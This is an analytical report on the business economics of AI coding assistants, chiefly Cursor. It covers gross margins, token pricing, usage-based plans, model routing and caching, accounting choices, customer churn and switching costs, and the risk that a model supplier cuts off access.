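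At the starting point, a light user brings in $12 of gross profit and a heavy user loses the company $72, so it takes six light users to pay for one heavy one. The company breaks even when one subscriber in seven, or about 14%, is a heavy user. The starting share is 10%, which leaves little room for an increase, especially as a flat price attracts the people who plan to use the product most. If a competitor introduces a usage limit, its heaviest users have a reason to move to a company without one.

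The typical subscriber is profitable in all three cases, so an appraiser who looks only at typical use will miss the problem. It is better to ask for several months of model costs, broken down by tenths of users ranked by use.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which then cost individuals $10 a month, had lost an average of more than $20 a month per user earlier that year. Some users cost Microsoft as much as $80 a month.

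### Why cheaper tokens have not guaranteed better margins

The price of a given level of model ability has fallen fast. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which came fairly close to the original GPT-4 on many tests. If a wrapper company's customers had wanted no better model and had kept using its product as they did in 2023, its model costs would have almost disappeared.

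But customers ask for the newest model, and its price has fallen much less. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, and the same for the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Customers have good reason to want the better model. A developer who earns $150,000 a year costs an employer about $75 an hour before benefits, so a model that saves twenty minutes of the developer's time is worth $25 of extra tokens. A wrapper company that offered only last year's model would spend less on each request, but it would probably lose the customer.

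Agents also use many more tokens per task than the chat and autocomplete products they replaced. A harness calls the model in a loop, and each pass normally resends the whole conversation so far. If the first pass sends *s* tokens and each later pass sends *m* more than the one before, the total input over *n* passes is *ns* + *mn*(*n* − 1)/2. The second term grows with the square of the number of passes.

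If an agent's first pass sends 20,000 input tokens and each later pass sends 2,000 more than the one before, a ten-pass task sends 290,000 input tokens in total and a hundred-pass task sends 11.9 million. The longer task has ten times as many passes but sends 41 times as many tokens. Even if the price per token then fell by 80%, the longer task would cost about eight times as much as the shorter one did at the old price. Harnesses reduce the token count by summarising old parts of the conversation, and caching, described below, makes the repeated text cheaper, but developers still give agents longer jobs as the agents become able to finish them.

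Competition also limits the benefit, since a cut in token prices helps competing wrappers just as much. The cut improves a company's margin for long only if customers would keep paying the company's old price, so the margin depends on switching costs as well as token prices.

### Cursor's margins, traced to their sources

Cursor has never published its gross margin. All the figures come from unnamed people who know its finances, through a few news outlets.

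The earliest detailed account, *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025), reported in August 2025 that Cursor's margins were negative overall and varied from week to week. Ordinary subscription software usually has a gross margin of 70% to 80%. The largest losses came from a group of individual developers who used far more than their subscriptions paid for, and much of that money went to Anthropic.

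Dotan did not give a percentage, but we can estimate a lower limit from other numbers in the article. Cursor had about 150 employees, annualised revenue above $500 million, and a monthly cash burn apparently in single-digit millions of dollars. If salaries came to $4 million a month, gross losses could account for at most about $6 million of the burn, on monthly revenue of at least $42 million. The gross margin would then be no lower than about −15%. This is a weak inference, because customers who pay for a year in advance bring in cash before Cursor has to serve them.

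The only precise figure for Cursor's gross margin is −23%, for the quarter ending in January 2026. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reported it in late April and added that the margin had only recently turned positive. TechCrunch's *Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation*, published on 17 April, also described a slight gross profit, and attributed it to Composer and cheaper outside models such as Kimi. Cursor was trying to sell shares at the time, so people close to the deal had a reason to pass on good news. Still, two outlets reported the same change within about ten days.

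Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, has published two figures for Cursor that seem to conflict. Its company profile lists Cursor as slightly profitable as of April 2026. In June, Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, also published by Sacra, put the margin at about −20%. Together, they suggest that Cursor's margin fell sharply in two months.

The margin probably rose, from −23% around the turn of the year to slightly above zero by April. The profile cites no source for its figure, but its wording closely follows TechCrunch's report. Asplund gives neither a source nor a period for the −20%, which is most likely a rounded version of The Information's −23% for the quarter to January. If so, the older number appeared in the later article. Nobody has published a reliable figure for any month after April.

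The improvement is believable. At a margin of −23%, Cursor spent $1.23 to serve each dollar of revenue, so it had to cut that cost by about 19% to reach zero. If nearly all the cost was model use, moving a quarter of all use to a model that costs a quarter as much would achieve almost exactly that. The Information put annualised revenue at $2.7 billion in March, so each percentage point of margin was worth $27 million a year. But to reach the 75% margin that is normal for software, Cursor would have had to cut the remaining cost of each dollar of revenue by another three quarters.

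The reports agree more on which customers were profitable. Dotan's sources said enterprise contracts had far better margins because they combined per-seat and usage charges. TechCrunch's sources said that sales to large enterprises had become profitable while individual accounts still lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, which summarises reporting by Forbes, also reports losses on consumer plans and profits on business plans.

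Sacra's profile puts large companies at about 60% of Cursor's revenue, which allows a rough estimate of how low the margin on the rest may have been. Suppose the overall margin was 2% and the margin on large companies was 30%, an invented figure. The other 40% of revenue must have had a margin of −40%. If large companies grew to 80% of revenue and neither margin changed, the overall margin would rise to 16%. Cursor could therefore improve its overall margin just by selling more to enterprises, so an appraiser should check whether a rising margin comes from lower costs of serving customers or only from a different mix of customers.

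Outsiders have been able to see even less since August 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX counts Cursor within its AI business, whose third-quarter revenue of $7.6 billion also includes computing leases and Grok. Any margin for Cursor alone would now depend on what SpaceX charges it for computing. Cursor would look very profitable if SpaceX charged it only for electricity, but not if it charged market rent.

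### Other companies and the investors' surveys

Other sellers of AI coding tools had similar trouble, although the public figures are mostly from 2025. Replit, which lets people build and run applications by describing them, had a gross margin of 36% in February 2025, according to press reports. The margin fell to −14% in April, after Replit released a more independent agent that used more tokens, and rose to 23% in July. Press reports that summer put the gross margin of Lovable, a Swedish company with a similar product, at about 35%. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Windsurf's margins had been very negative before its sale.

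Replit's figures are the most useful of these because they follow one company through a product release. The margin fell by 50 points in two months, so the margin in one good month is weak evidence of the margin for the year. A product improvement caused the drop, which would be strange in ordinary software but follows directly from the formula.

Bessemer, a venture capital firm, studied about twenty fast-growing AI startups for a report in August 2025. The fastest-growing group averaged about $40 million of annual recurring revenue in the first year of sales, with gross margins of about 25%. A slower group averaged about $3 million, with margins of about 60%. The sample is small and Bessemer chose it, but the pattern is consistent with companies growing faster by charging heavy users less than it costs to serve them.

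ICONIQ, another investment firm, surveyed about 300 software executives for a report in January 2026. The average gross margin on their AI products was 41% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. They forecast 52% for 2026, though they have an interest in that forecast coming true. The sample is much larger than Bessemer's, but it is a poor match for wrapper companies because many of the respondents run established software businesses that have added an AI product. These businesses can spread the cost of servers and support across everything they sell.

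Both firms also own shares in AI companies. Bessemer has backed several AI applications, and ICONIQ led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. The firms therefore gain if other investors believe that low margins are temporary, though this doesn't make their numbers false.

CRV, which also invests in AI applications, says that a company with a gross margin below 25% is probably just passing API costs through to its customers. Every reported margin for Cursor is below 25%, yet CRV's article presents Cursor as a company that grew out of being a wrapper. A low margin can mean that customers won't pay more, or that the company has chosen not to charge more yet. An appraiser can tell which is true only by looking at what happened when the company raised its prices.

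### Charging for use

The most direct remedy is to make heavy users pay for what they use. Suppose the company in the worked example includes $20 of tokens in each subscription and sells any further tokens at cost. A heavy user who costs the company $92 now pays $90. If nobody changes behaviour, average revenue rises to $27 per subscriber, gross profit rises from $3.60 to $10.60, and the gross margin rises from 18% to 39%.

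If the company sells extra tokens at cost, it still loses $2 on each heavy user. With a 20% markup on those tokens, a heavy user pays $104 and brings in $12 of gross profit, the same as a light user. The overall margin is then 42%. If all the heavy users left, the margin would rise to 60%, but the company would have less gross profit and much less revenue. A company that looked only at its margin might therefore drive away customers worth keeping.

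Heavy users may not accept the markup, because they can buy the same tokens from the supplier without it, or they may move to a first-party product with a subsidised plan. Some customers use the product less because a bill that changes every month is harder to budget for. These reactions are hard to predict from a spreadsheet, and Cursor's experience in 2025 is the best-known example.

Cursor's $20 Pro plan used to include 500 fast requests a month, however much work each one took. That suited short questions, but with agents the work per request varied widely, and Cursor later said the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. On 16 June 2025 it replaced the request limit with $20 of model use at API prices, or about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the job site Simplify. In effect, the price of a request rose from 4 cents to almost 9.

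Some users spent their allowance in a few prompts and then found unexpected charges. On 4 July Cursor apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for surprise charges since 16 June, but complaints about unclear limits continued. Dotan's account of negative margins came a month later, and the quarter with a −23% margin came half a year after that, so the new plan did not fix the margin by itself. The margin might have been worse without it, since agents were using more and more tokens.

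Despite the dispute, Cursor extended pricing that varies with the work to business teams and to its "Auto" setting, which picks a model for the user, as Sacra's profile notes. Annualised revenue rose from about $500 million in mid-2025 to $2 billion in February 2026, so the dispute did not stop growth. Cursor may have lost goodwill among the individual developers who first made it popular, which revenue figures would not show.

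Cursor's Ultra plan still looks generous. It costs $200 a month, ten times the price of Pro, and offers twenty times the use. If Pro includes $20 of use at API prices, Ultra includes $400 of use for $200. The plan can make money only if most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, or if Cursor pays suppliers well below the list price or runs the work on its own models. An appraiser should ask what share of the allowance Ultra subscribers use.

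Other companies also moved toward charging by use. In June 2025 GitHub began enforcing monthly limits on Copilot requests to the more advanced models and charging 4 cents for each extra request. At about the same time, Replit replaced its fixed price of 25 cents per step with one that depends on how much work its agent does. In October 2025 Warp, which makes a command-line program with AI agents, replaced its older plans with a single $20-a-month plan that includes 1,500 credits. Monetization Memo's *$1 Billion in Revenue and Losing Money* describes Warp's change as a sign that metered use was becoming the default.

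A company can charge for use more easily when its competitors do too, because customers who leave in anger will find usage-based pricing elsewhere. Charging this way also makes revenue less predictable.

### Routing, caching and in-house models

A company can also reduce its cost per request by routing easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Suppose a cheap model costs a fraction *c* of the expensive one and fails on a fraction *f* of its requests, which then go to the expensive model. The expected cost of these requests is *c* + *f* times the cost of using only the expensive model, so routing saves money when *c* + *f* is below 1.

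In the worked example, suppose the company routes half of all use to a model that costs a fifth as much, and one attempt in five fails and has to be rerun on the original model. That half now costs 40% of what it did, the average model cost falls from $14.40 to $10.08, and the margin rises from 18% to about 40%. This assumes that the software detects every failure. In practice, the developer using the product often finds the failure after reading bad code for ten minutes, and the margin doesn't account for that lost time. Customers who pay for the best model may also object if the product uses a weaker one without telling them.

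Caching reduces the cost of repeated text. When an agent sends the same files and instructions on every pass, the supplier can keep the processed version and charge less to read it again. Under its standard terms, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text read from the cache, and a quarter more than the normal price to store it for five minutes.

The password-reset page from the first section cost $2.30 over ten passes. Suppose 36,000 of the 40,000 input tokens in each pass after the first are repeats. With Anthropic's discount and surcharge, the first pass costs 28 cents and each later one about 7 cents, for a total of 94 cents, or about 40% of the original cost.

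The saving from caching depends on a carefully built harness. The cache applies only to text that matches from the beginning, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of each request loses the discount on everything below it. The cache also expires if a developer takes a long break, such as for lunch. Each model has its own cache, so routing a task to a cheaper model halfway through means paying that model's full price to read the whole conversation. A company therefore can't simply add the savings from caching and routing together.

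Caching is also the easiest remedy for competitors to copy, since every customer of the supplier gets the same discount. It probably helps a company keep up with competitors more than it helps it get ahead of them.

In-house models offer the largest saving for a company that can afford them. Sacra's profile lists Cursor's in-house model, Composer 2, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Without caching, the password page would cost about 23 cents at those prices, a tenth of the earlier figure, or 68 cents on the faster version. Cursor charges its customers these prices, so its own cost may be lower, unless it sells Composer at a loss to attract use. The saving would be smaller if Composer needed more passes than the expensive model.

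Customers must also be willing to use the cheaper model. In the worked example, half of use moves in-house, but developers choose their own models in Cursor, and many choose one of the suppliers' best models. If only 10% of use had moved, the margin would have risen from 18% to 23%. Cursor can encourage the change by offering larger allowances for its own models, but this gives up part of the saving.

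Some of the rest may also go to customers, since Cursor told them to expect lower costs after the SpaceX purchase. A buyer who expects cheap computing to raise the margin should ask how much of the saving Cursor has promised to pass on.

### What a reported margin can leave out

Private companies have considerable freedom in how they calculate gross margin, and young ones often show investors unaudited figures. Two choices in the calculation matter most for wrapper companies.

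Gross margin depends partly on how a company records the cost of free users. Many products have a free version, whose users also consume tokens. The Information reports that some startups, including Cursor, record part of this model use as marketing instead of as a cost of serving customers. This raises the gross margin without changing total losses. Suppose the company in the worked example has four free users for every subscriber, and each free user consumes 75 cents of tokens a month. Its margin stays at 18% if it records that $3 per subscriber as marketing, but falls to 3% if it records it as a serving cost.

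A reasonable argument for the first method is that a free version attracts paying customers, as an advertisement does, and that a company could stop offering it without failing anyone who has paid. The argument is weaker if few free users subscribe, or if the company also counts the costs of discounted or unusually heavy subscribers as marketing. It isn't clear how much of its model costs Cursor counted as marketing, or whether the −23% margin includes those costs. Two companies that both report a 40% margin may therefore have very different businesses, and an appraiser can compare them only after counting all users' model use as a cost of revenue.

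The other choice is how to account for training. Companies normally record the cost of training an in-house model as research, which is excluded from gross margin. When a company uses a supplier's API, the token price includes a contribution to the supplier's research, and this lowers the company's gross margin. If the company moves those requests to its own model, it pays for its own research instead, so part of the improvement in gross margin comes from recording research costs in a different category.

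In the worked example, moving half of all use to an in-house model saves $5.40 per subscriber each month, or $64.80 a year. If training costs $40 million a year, the company needs about 617,000 subscribers before the model pays for itself. With a million subscribers, training costs $3.33 per subscriber each month. The reported margin is 45%, but subtracting training costs lowers it to about 28%, so the margin has risen 10 points from the original 18%, not 27. With 100,000 subscribers, the company would lose about $33.5 million a year on the model and still report a 45% margin.

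It is safer to subtract each year's training costs in full than to treat them as an investment and spread them over later years. Spreading them would be fair for a model with a long life, but each version of Composer had only a few months before the next replaced it.

Smaller choices can also change the figure. Cloud companies and model suppliers often give startups free credits, which reduce reported costs until they run out. Some companies don't count customer support, or the engineers who keep the product running, as serving costs. Reported revenue can also depend on the company's role in the sale. If a customer pays $100 for a plan that includes $90 of tokens, the company may record $100 of revenue at a margin of 10%. If it only arranges the purchase for the supplier, accounting rules may require it to record $10 of revenue at a margin of nearly 100%. The company earns $10 either way,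 but at 20 times revenue the contract would be valued at $2,000 under the first method and $200 under the second.

An appraiser can avoid most of these problems by starting from the bills. The company's payments to model suppliers and computing providers over a full quarter, plus any credits it used, show what its models cost, however it labels those costs. The appraiser can divide that total by the quarter's revenue to compare companies, then split it between paying users, free users and training.

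## Measuring how easily customers can leave

In the previous section's example, a coding assistant that moved half of its use to an in-house model earned a 45% gross margin, or $9 a month on each $20 subscription. What a subscriber is worth depends on how many months of that $9 the company collects. If the same fraction *c* of subscribers leaves every month, the average stay is 1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … = 1/*c* months, so

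value of a customer = monthly gross profit / *c*

At 3% monthly churn, the average subscriber stays about 33 months and is worth $300, compared with ten months and $90 at 10% churn. Discounting future profits at 1% a month lowers these values to about $227 and $83.

These figures leave out the cost of winning the customer. If advertising and free trials cost $100 per new subscriber, the company gains $200 on each one at 3% churn and loses $10 at 10%, before discounting. A company with a million subscribers and 10% churn also has to find 100,000 new ones every month to stay the same size.

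Churn also shows how much pricing power a company has. If the company raises its price from $20 to $25 and its costs don't change, it earns $14 a month from each customer instead of $9. If churn was 3% before the increase, each customer becomes more valuable as long as churn stays below about 4.7%. An appraiser should ask how many more customers than usual left after the last price rise. Cursor's revenue can't be used to judge this for its June 2025 price change, because new customers would have hidden the losses.

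### Changing models and changing products

A Cursor user who is unhappy with Claude can pick Gemini from a menu or leave Cursor for another product. Easy switching between models helps a wrapper company because its suppliers have to compete for its requests, but it hurts the company if customers can easily switch products. General statements about low switching costs in AI often mix the two. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, for example, Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, calls the cost of switching between models minimal. But the example is OpenAI's Codex, and switching to it from Claude Code means changing products as well as models.

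Some users don't change models even when switching takes almost no effort. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz studied users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers' models. Some models kept a group of early users who had found that the model suited their work, while later users tended to move on to the next release. The study counted users as retained if they came back in any later month, even after a gap, so it shows somewhat more loyalty than a count of continuous users would. If a wrapper company's customers are this attached to one model, the company has less bargaining power with that model's supplier, even if it offers alternatives.

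Cursor has recently made switching models more expensive for its customers. Its older paid plans include a monthly allowance for other suppliers' models. According to *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), customers who have joined since October 2026 pay the full API price for Claude or Gemini from the first request, and their subscriptions cover only Grok and Composer. Many team contracts add 25 cents per million tokens for outside models, so a team that uses 400 million tokens a month on them pays an extra $100. This may encourage customers to use Cursor's own models, but a customer who mainly wants Claude now has less reason to get it through Cursor.

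### Discounting early to charge more later

In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), the economist Paul Klemperer distinguished three kinds of switching costs: the trouble of changing accounts, the time spent learning a new product, and costs that sellers create deliberately, such as the loss of a loyalty discount. Even if two products are equally good for a new buyer, someone who has used one for a year would lose something by switching to the other.

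Sellers who expect to charge customers more once they are locked in have a reason to discount early. Suppose it costs $11 a month, or $132 a year, to serve a subscriber, and a subscriber who has used a product for a year would lose $60 by leaving. Suppose also that rivals offer an equally good product at cost. In the second year, the company can charge up to $192 before the subscriber gains by leaving. Every seller knows this, so in the simplest case they compete for new subscribers until the first year's price falls to $72. The subscriber then pays $264 over the two years, which is what the service costs. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs" in their 2007 survey of the research, *Coordination and Lock-In*.

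A wrapper company's early losses can therefore be a sensible investment. But the example also shows that a company can lock in its customers and still make no money overall, because the discounts needed to win them from competitors can be as large as the later profit. An investor who buys in after the discounts gets a better deal, provided the customers really are locked in.

The plan can fail in several ways, most of which apply to coding assistants. For example, the switching cost may be smaller than the discount. If the company gives a subscriber a $60 discount but leaving costs the subscriber only $10, the company earns back only $10.

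A company with one public price cannot charge its old customers more without also putting off new ones. In a fast-growing market, where most customers are new, it may keep the price low for years. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi found a similar effect for orange juice and margarine. They estimated shoppers' loyalty to brands and calculated that it lowered prices, because sellers cut prices to attract buyers who would then stay.

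A rival can also offset a customer's switching cost with a discount. In April 2026 WIRED reported that several developers had moved most of their work from Cursor to Claude Code and Codex, largely because a $200 subscription there could buy well over $1,000 of use. Ronald Mannak, who runs a startup that makes AI tools for Apple developers, said the choice depended mostly on which tool had the most generous limit. A developer who values their time at $75 an hour and needs two hours to change tools loses $150 once, which a heavy user could recover in the first week.

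Finally, a product can change so much that customers have to learn something new even if they stay. Forbes' *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026) reports that Cursor's employees returned in January 2026 to a meeting titled "War Time", after seeing Claude Opus 4.5 complete whole features without a person checking each line. Developers who switch from editing by hand to directing several agents have to form new habits in any product, so their old habits no longer keep them with Cursor.

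### What a developer and a large company lose

The table gives rough estimates of what it costs to leave a coding assistant.

| What they lose | One developer | A company with 1,000 developers | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Hours to a few days of slower work | The same for each developer, plus training | Similar editors, and agents that take plain English |
| Project instructions | Minutes | Days, across many projects | Shared formats such as AGENTS.md |
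| Connections to other software | An hour or two | Weeks | MCP and import functions |
| Automations and saved memory | Often little | Weeks or months of rebuilding | Little so far |
| Security approval | Nothing | Up to several months | Choosing a seller the company has already approved |
| Contract | The rest of the month | Often the rest of the year | Adding a second tool before the contract ends |

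The table omits the most important item, the code, because neither customer loses it. The code stays in the customer's own repository, so two colleagues can work on the same project with different assistants. Older business software often holds the customer's records itself, so a company that leaves Salesforce has to move years of sales history, and all its salespeople have to switch at about the same time. With coding assistants, each team can decide separately whether and when to leave.

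For a large company, the cost of switching tools depends mostly on how long its developers take to adjust. At $75 an hour, 1,000 developers losing a day each costs $600,000, which is more than a year of their subscriptions at $40 a month each. If they lose two hours each, the cost is $150,000. An appraiser can ask a few customers who have changed tools how long their developers took to adjust, which is better evidence than the seller's estimate.

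Shared standards have reduced much of the remaining difficulty of switching. A project can keep its instructions in AGENTS.md, a plain text file that many agents read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists AGENTS.md files, tests, prompts and ordinary source code among the things that move easily between products. MCP connections move only partly, because each product configures them differently. Memory stored in an account and automations built on one company's platform are the hardest to move.

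Import functions automate some of this work. Grok Build's terminal program has a command that copies settings from Claude Code, including permissions, MCP connections, environment variables and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work). Cornelißen advises checking the environment variables for passwords before the import and the permissions afterwards, so a careful company still has some work to do. An import function can help a company attract its rivals' customers, but it doesn't help the company keep its own, and rivals can just as easily write one for Cursor's settings.

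Cursor has also been adding features that are harder to give up. Sacra's profile describes agents that run on a schedule or respond to events in Slack and GitHub, agents that check code for security problems, and the agreed purchase of Graphite, a code-review service. These become part of how a whole company works, so removing them takes more than one developer's decision. Because of the name change, Cornelißen told teams to search their issue templates, Slack workflows, bots and internal guides for "@Cursor", since they are supposed to write "@Build" from 7 December. A team leaving Cursor would have to search the same places.

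The older subscriptions give customers another reason to stay. Existing customers can keep their old price and features, including the allowance for other suppliers' models, but they can't go back once they switch to a new plan. Someone who cancelled and later returned would presumably have to take a new plan too. Sellers create this kind of switching cost on purpose, and it lasts only while SpaceX keeps the old plans attractive.

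### Cursor's falling share and rising revenue

The most widely repeated evidence that customers left Cursor is its falling share of spending on AI coding tools. Among Ramp's cardholders, that share fell from about 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, when Claude Code had about 50%. *The Application-Layer Trap* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) takes these figures from CNBC's reporting of Ramp's data. It dates Claude Code's launch to July 2025, although the product was already on sale by then, so its account of cause and effect needs some caution.

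Ramp provides cards and payment software to more than 50,000 businesses in the United States, according to VentureBeat (2026). The sample therefore provides little evidence about Europe or Asia, and it leaves out developers who pay for their own tools. Some changes in card spending reflect a deliberate purchasing decision by the company, as Tech Jacks Solutions argues they all do, but a single engineer can also put a $20 subscription on a company card.

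A company's share of spending can fall without customers leaving. Cursor's run rate rose about sixfold over the same period, from roughly $500 million to $3 billion. Suppose Ramp's customers spent $100 on coding tools in June 2025, including $41 on Cursor, and that their spending on Cursor then grew as fast as its total revenue. In May 2026 they would have spent $246 on Cursor. If that was 26% of their spending on coding tools, the total was about $946, and spending on competing tools had risen from $59 to $700, about twice as fast as spending on Cursor.

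Cursor's market share and revenue are consistent with very different amounts of churn. Cursor could have kept every customer it had in June 2025 and sold each of them six times as much, or it could have lost half of them and made up the difference with new customers and heavier use. A buyer would be getting a very different business in each case.

Other payment data suggest that Cursor lost some customers, but not many. Brex, another corporate-card company, told Fortune (2025) that its customers' spending on Cursor grew 1,000% in 2025, rising every month. Forbes reported that growth continued at both Ramp and Brex through February 2026, but that the share of Ramp's AI-buying businesses that paid for Cursor was declining slightly. Those that still paid were probably spending more. Agents' heavier token use would explain the extra spending, but it would also mean that some of the growth brought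 in little gross profit.

Ramp also publishes a page about Cursor that seems to contradict the fall in share. According to the page, 95% of organisations that buy AI coding tools use Cursor, almost the same as a year earlier, so the category probably leaves out Claude Code, which many companies buy as part of a general Claude subscription. The page also lists a "competitor switch rate" that rose from 18% in June 2025 to 42% in August 2026, without defining it. The rate may measure how many of Cursor's customers came from a rival, which would be good news for Cursor. It can't be the share of customers who leave for a competitor each month, because adoption would have collapsed. An appraiser should not use the number without a definition.

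*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies now receive 70% of that spending, which leaves about $10 billion for the rest. A company can lose share of a growing market for some time without its revenue falling, so weak retention becomes visible only when the market slows.

### Customers who use several tools

Many developers use more than one AI coding assistant. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed its readers in 2026 and found that Claude Code had become the most used AI coding tool. According to COR Summit, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code and 42% used Cursor. These figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of them used both. The newsletter's readers probably try new tools sooner than most programmers.

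Some businesses also buy from more than one model supplier. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, reported that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. In April 2026, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, but only 50.6% paid for any AI, so at least 16% must have paid both. Kharazian suggests that companies may want different tools for different jobs, in which case the overlap will last, or that they may be testing a second supplier before settling on one.

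Customers that a wrapper company shares with rivals are easier to win and easier to lose. A developer can try Cursor without giving up other tools, then later move most work to Claude Code and keep paying Cursor $20 a month out of habit or just for the autocomplete. At the language-learning company Speak, Forbes found 50 engineers who mostly used Claude Code and still used Cursor to review changes, but less and less. Speak would still count as a retained customer in any churn figure.

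Customers tend to use a product less before they cancel their subscriptions. If the company charges by use, its revenue falls at once. If it charges a flat price, its margin may even improve for a few months, because light users cost so little to serve. An appraiser should ask for weekly use per paying customer as well as churn, and should be suspicious of a rising margin if use is falling.

Recent customer behaviour seems to give mixed evidence about switching costs. The Information reported that companies moved "en masse" to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often in place of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which suggests that switching costs are low. But many of them stayed with Claude Code when it became more expensive, although Codex had improved. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* notes that Codex is cheaper and roughly comparable, yet Anthropic has more demand than it can serve.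 It concludes that businesses have real preferences, which may not depend only on performance.

Customers can stay because they like a product or because leaving is difficult. Both keep churn low, but liking a product offers no protection once a better one appears. Companies that had changed tools a few months earlier had shown they could switch, so preference seems the likelier reason they stayed with Claude Code. But they may have just finished security reviews and training and not wanted to repeat them. The move away from Cursor is clearer evidence because it shows what customers did when many of them thought a rival was better.

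Large companies switched less. In the Pragmatic Engineer survey, 56% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot, which COR Summit attributes to purchasing cycles, existing GitHub contracts and a preference for Microsoft's products. Ramp (2026) similarly argues that the AI sellers with real lock-in are Google and Microsoft, whose customers already depend on their other software. A wrapper company that sells only a coding assistant has no other products for its customers to depend on.

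### Retention by customer group

To measure churn properly, a company groups customers by the month they joined and follows each group, or cohort, over time. Total subscriber numbers can rise while every cohort shrinks.

Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* measures customer retention with credit-card data. After three quarters, 74% of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying, while most AI tools had kept only 20% to 40% of theirs. If customers left at a steady rate, ChatGPT would lose about 3.3% of them a month and the other tools about 10% to 16%. At $9 of gross profit a month, a customer would be worth about $270 at ChatGPT's rate and $55 to $93 at the others'. The data cover AI tools in general, so coding assistants may do better or worse.

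However, customers are much more likely to leave in the first few months than later, since many people will pay $20 to try something for a month. a16z, which has invested in Cursor, therefore recommends measuring the retention of AI applications from the third month.

Suppose 1,000 people subscribe, 600 remain after three months and 480 remain after a year. Monthly churn averages about 5.9% over the whole year, which gives a value of about $150 per subscriber under the formula. From the third month to the end of the year, churn averages about 2.4%, which gives about $370. If the later rate continues and the early losses are evenly spread, adding up the payments gives about $240 for each person who signed up. The $370 figure is right for a customer who has already stayed three months, but the company had to pay to attract all 1,000.

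Companies that sell to businesses usually report net dollar retention instead. This is what last year's customers pay now, divided by what they paid then, so it includes upgrades as well as cancellations. Tunguz (2026), in *The Sword of Damocles in Software*, analysed 374 quarterly figures from software companies and found that the bottom quartile had reached breakeven in 2026, meaning that extra spending by the customers who stayed only just made up for the money lost from those who left or cut back. Even these companies keep far more revenue than an AI tool that loses over half its customers in nine months, though the comparison is unfair to AI tools because it compares business contracts with individual subscriptions.

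Net dollar retention can also make a wrapper company look healthier than it is. Suppose 100 customers each pay $100 a month. Over a year, 30 leave and the other 70 double their spending because their agents use more tokens. Monthly revenue rises from $10,000 to $14,000, so net dollar retention is 140%, which would be excellent for ordinary software. But if the company sells the extra tokens at cost, its gross profit has fallen by 30%. For a wrapper company, an appraiser should calculate retention using gross profit instead of revenue.

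### Enterprise renewals

The best retention figure for Cursor covers its largest customers. A person familiar with the business told Forbes that Cursor had only ever lost one or two enterprise customers. According to Sacra's profile, Cursor reports tens of thousands of enterprise customers, so the source must have meant a much smaller group, probably those with individually negotiated contracts.

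Those contracts brought in only 13.6% of annualised revenue in November 2025, according to documents that Forbes saw. Total annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion, so the contracts were worth roughly $140 million a year. Most of the rest came from customers who could leave more easily, including companies on the Teams plan, which Forbes describes as easy to cancel. In February 2026, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage-servicing startup, cancelled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code because they no longer needed an editor.

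The enterprise share has probably grown since, but it is hard to say by how much. Forbes reported in March that businesses of all kinds provided about 60% of Cursor's revenue, but it could not determine how much of that came from enterprise contracts. Sacra gives the same 60% but attributes it to large corporate buyers. If both figures come from the same source, Sacra's wording makes Cursor's revenue look more secure than it was.

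Most of Cursor's enterprise customers had also probably not reached their first renewal when Forbes's source spoke. Large companies usually sign for at least a year, and Cursor's annualised revenue was only about $100 million at the start of 2025. A customer who signed in October 2025 and regretted it in January 2026 would still have counted as retained in March.

Many first renewals were due in the second half of 2026, just as SpaceX was taking over. Cornelißen advises teams to find out who their contract is now with, what their data-processing agreement covers and which subcontractors are involved. A company that has to repeat part of its security review anyway needs less extra work to consider a competitor at the same time.

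A customer can also renew but buy or use less. A company that renews for 400 developers instead of 1,000 still counts as a customer, and so does one that pays for 1,000 seats but has only 300 users. An appraiser should ask for a list of every contract that has reached its renewal date, with the number of seats, weekly users and gross profit before and after that date. If few contracts have reached it, the enterprise churn rate is still unknown, and the appraiser should not assume that it is close to zero.

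## Judging the risk that a model supplier cuts access or raises prices

A wrapper company can keep all its customers and still lose much of its profit if a model supplier stops selling to it or raises the price. Suppliers announced cutoffs for two well-known coding assistants, Windsurf in 2025 and Cursor in 2026. Both announcements came after a competitor of the supplier had moved to buy the company.

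### Anthropic and Windsurf

In the spring of 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. On 22 May Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models and gave Cursor direct access to them, but not Windsurf. Windsurf's users needed their own API keys to use the new models. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity.

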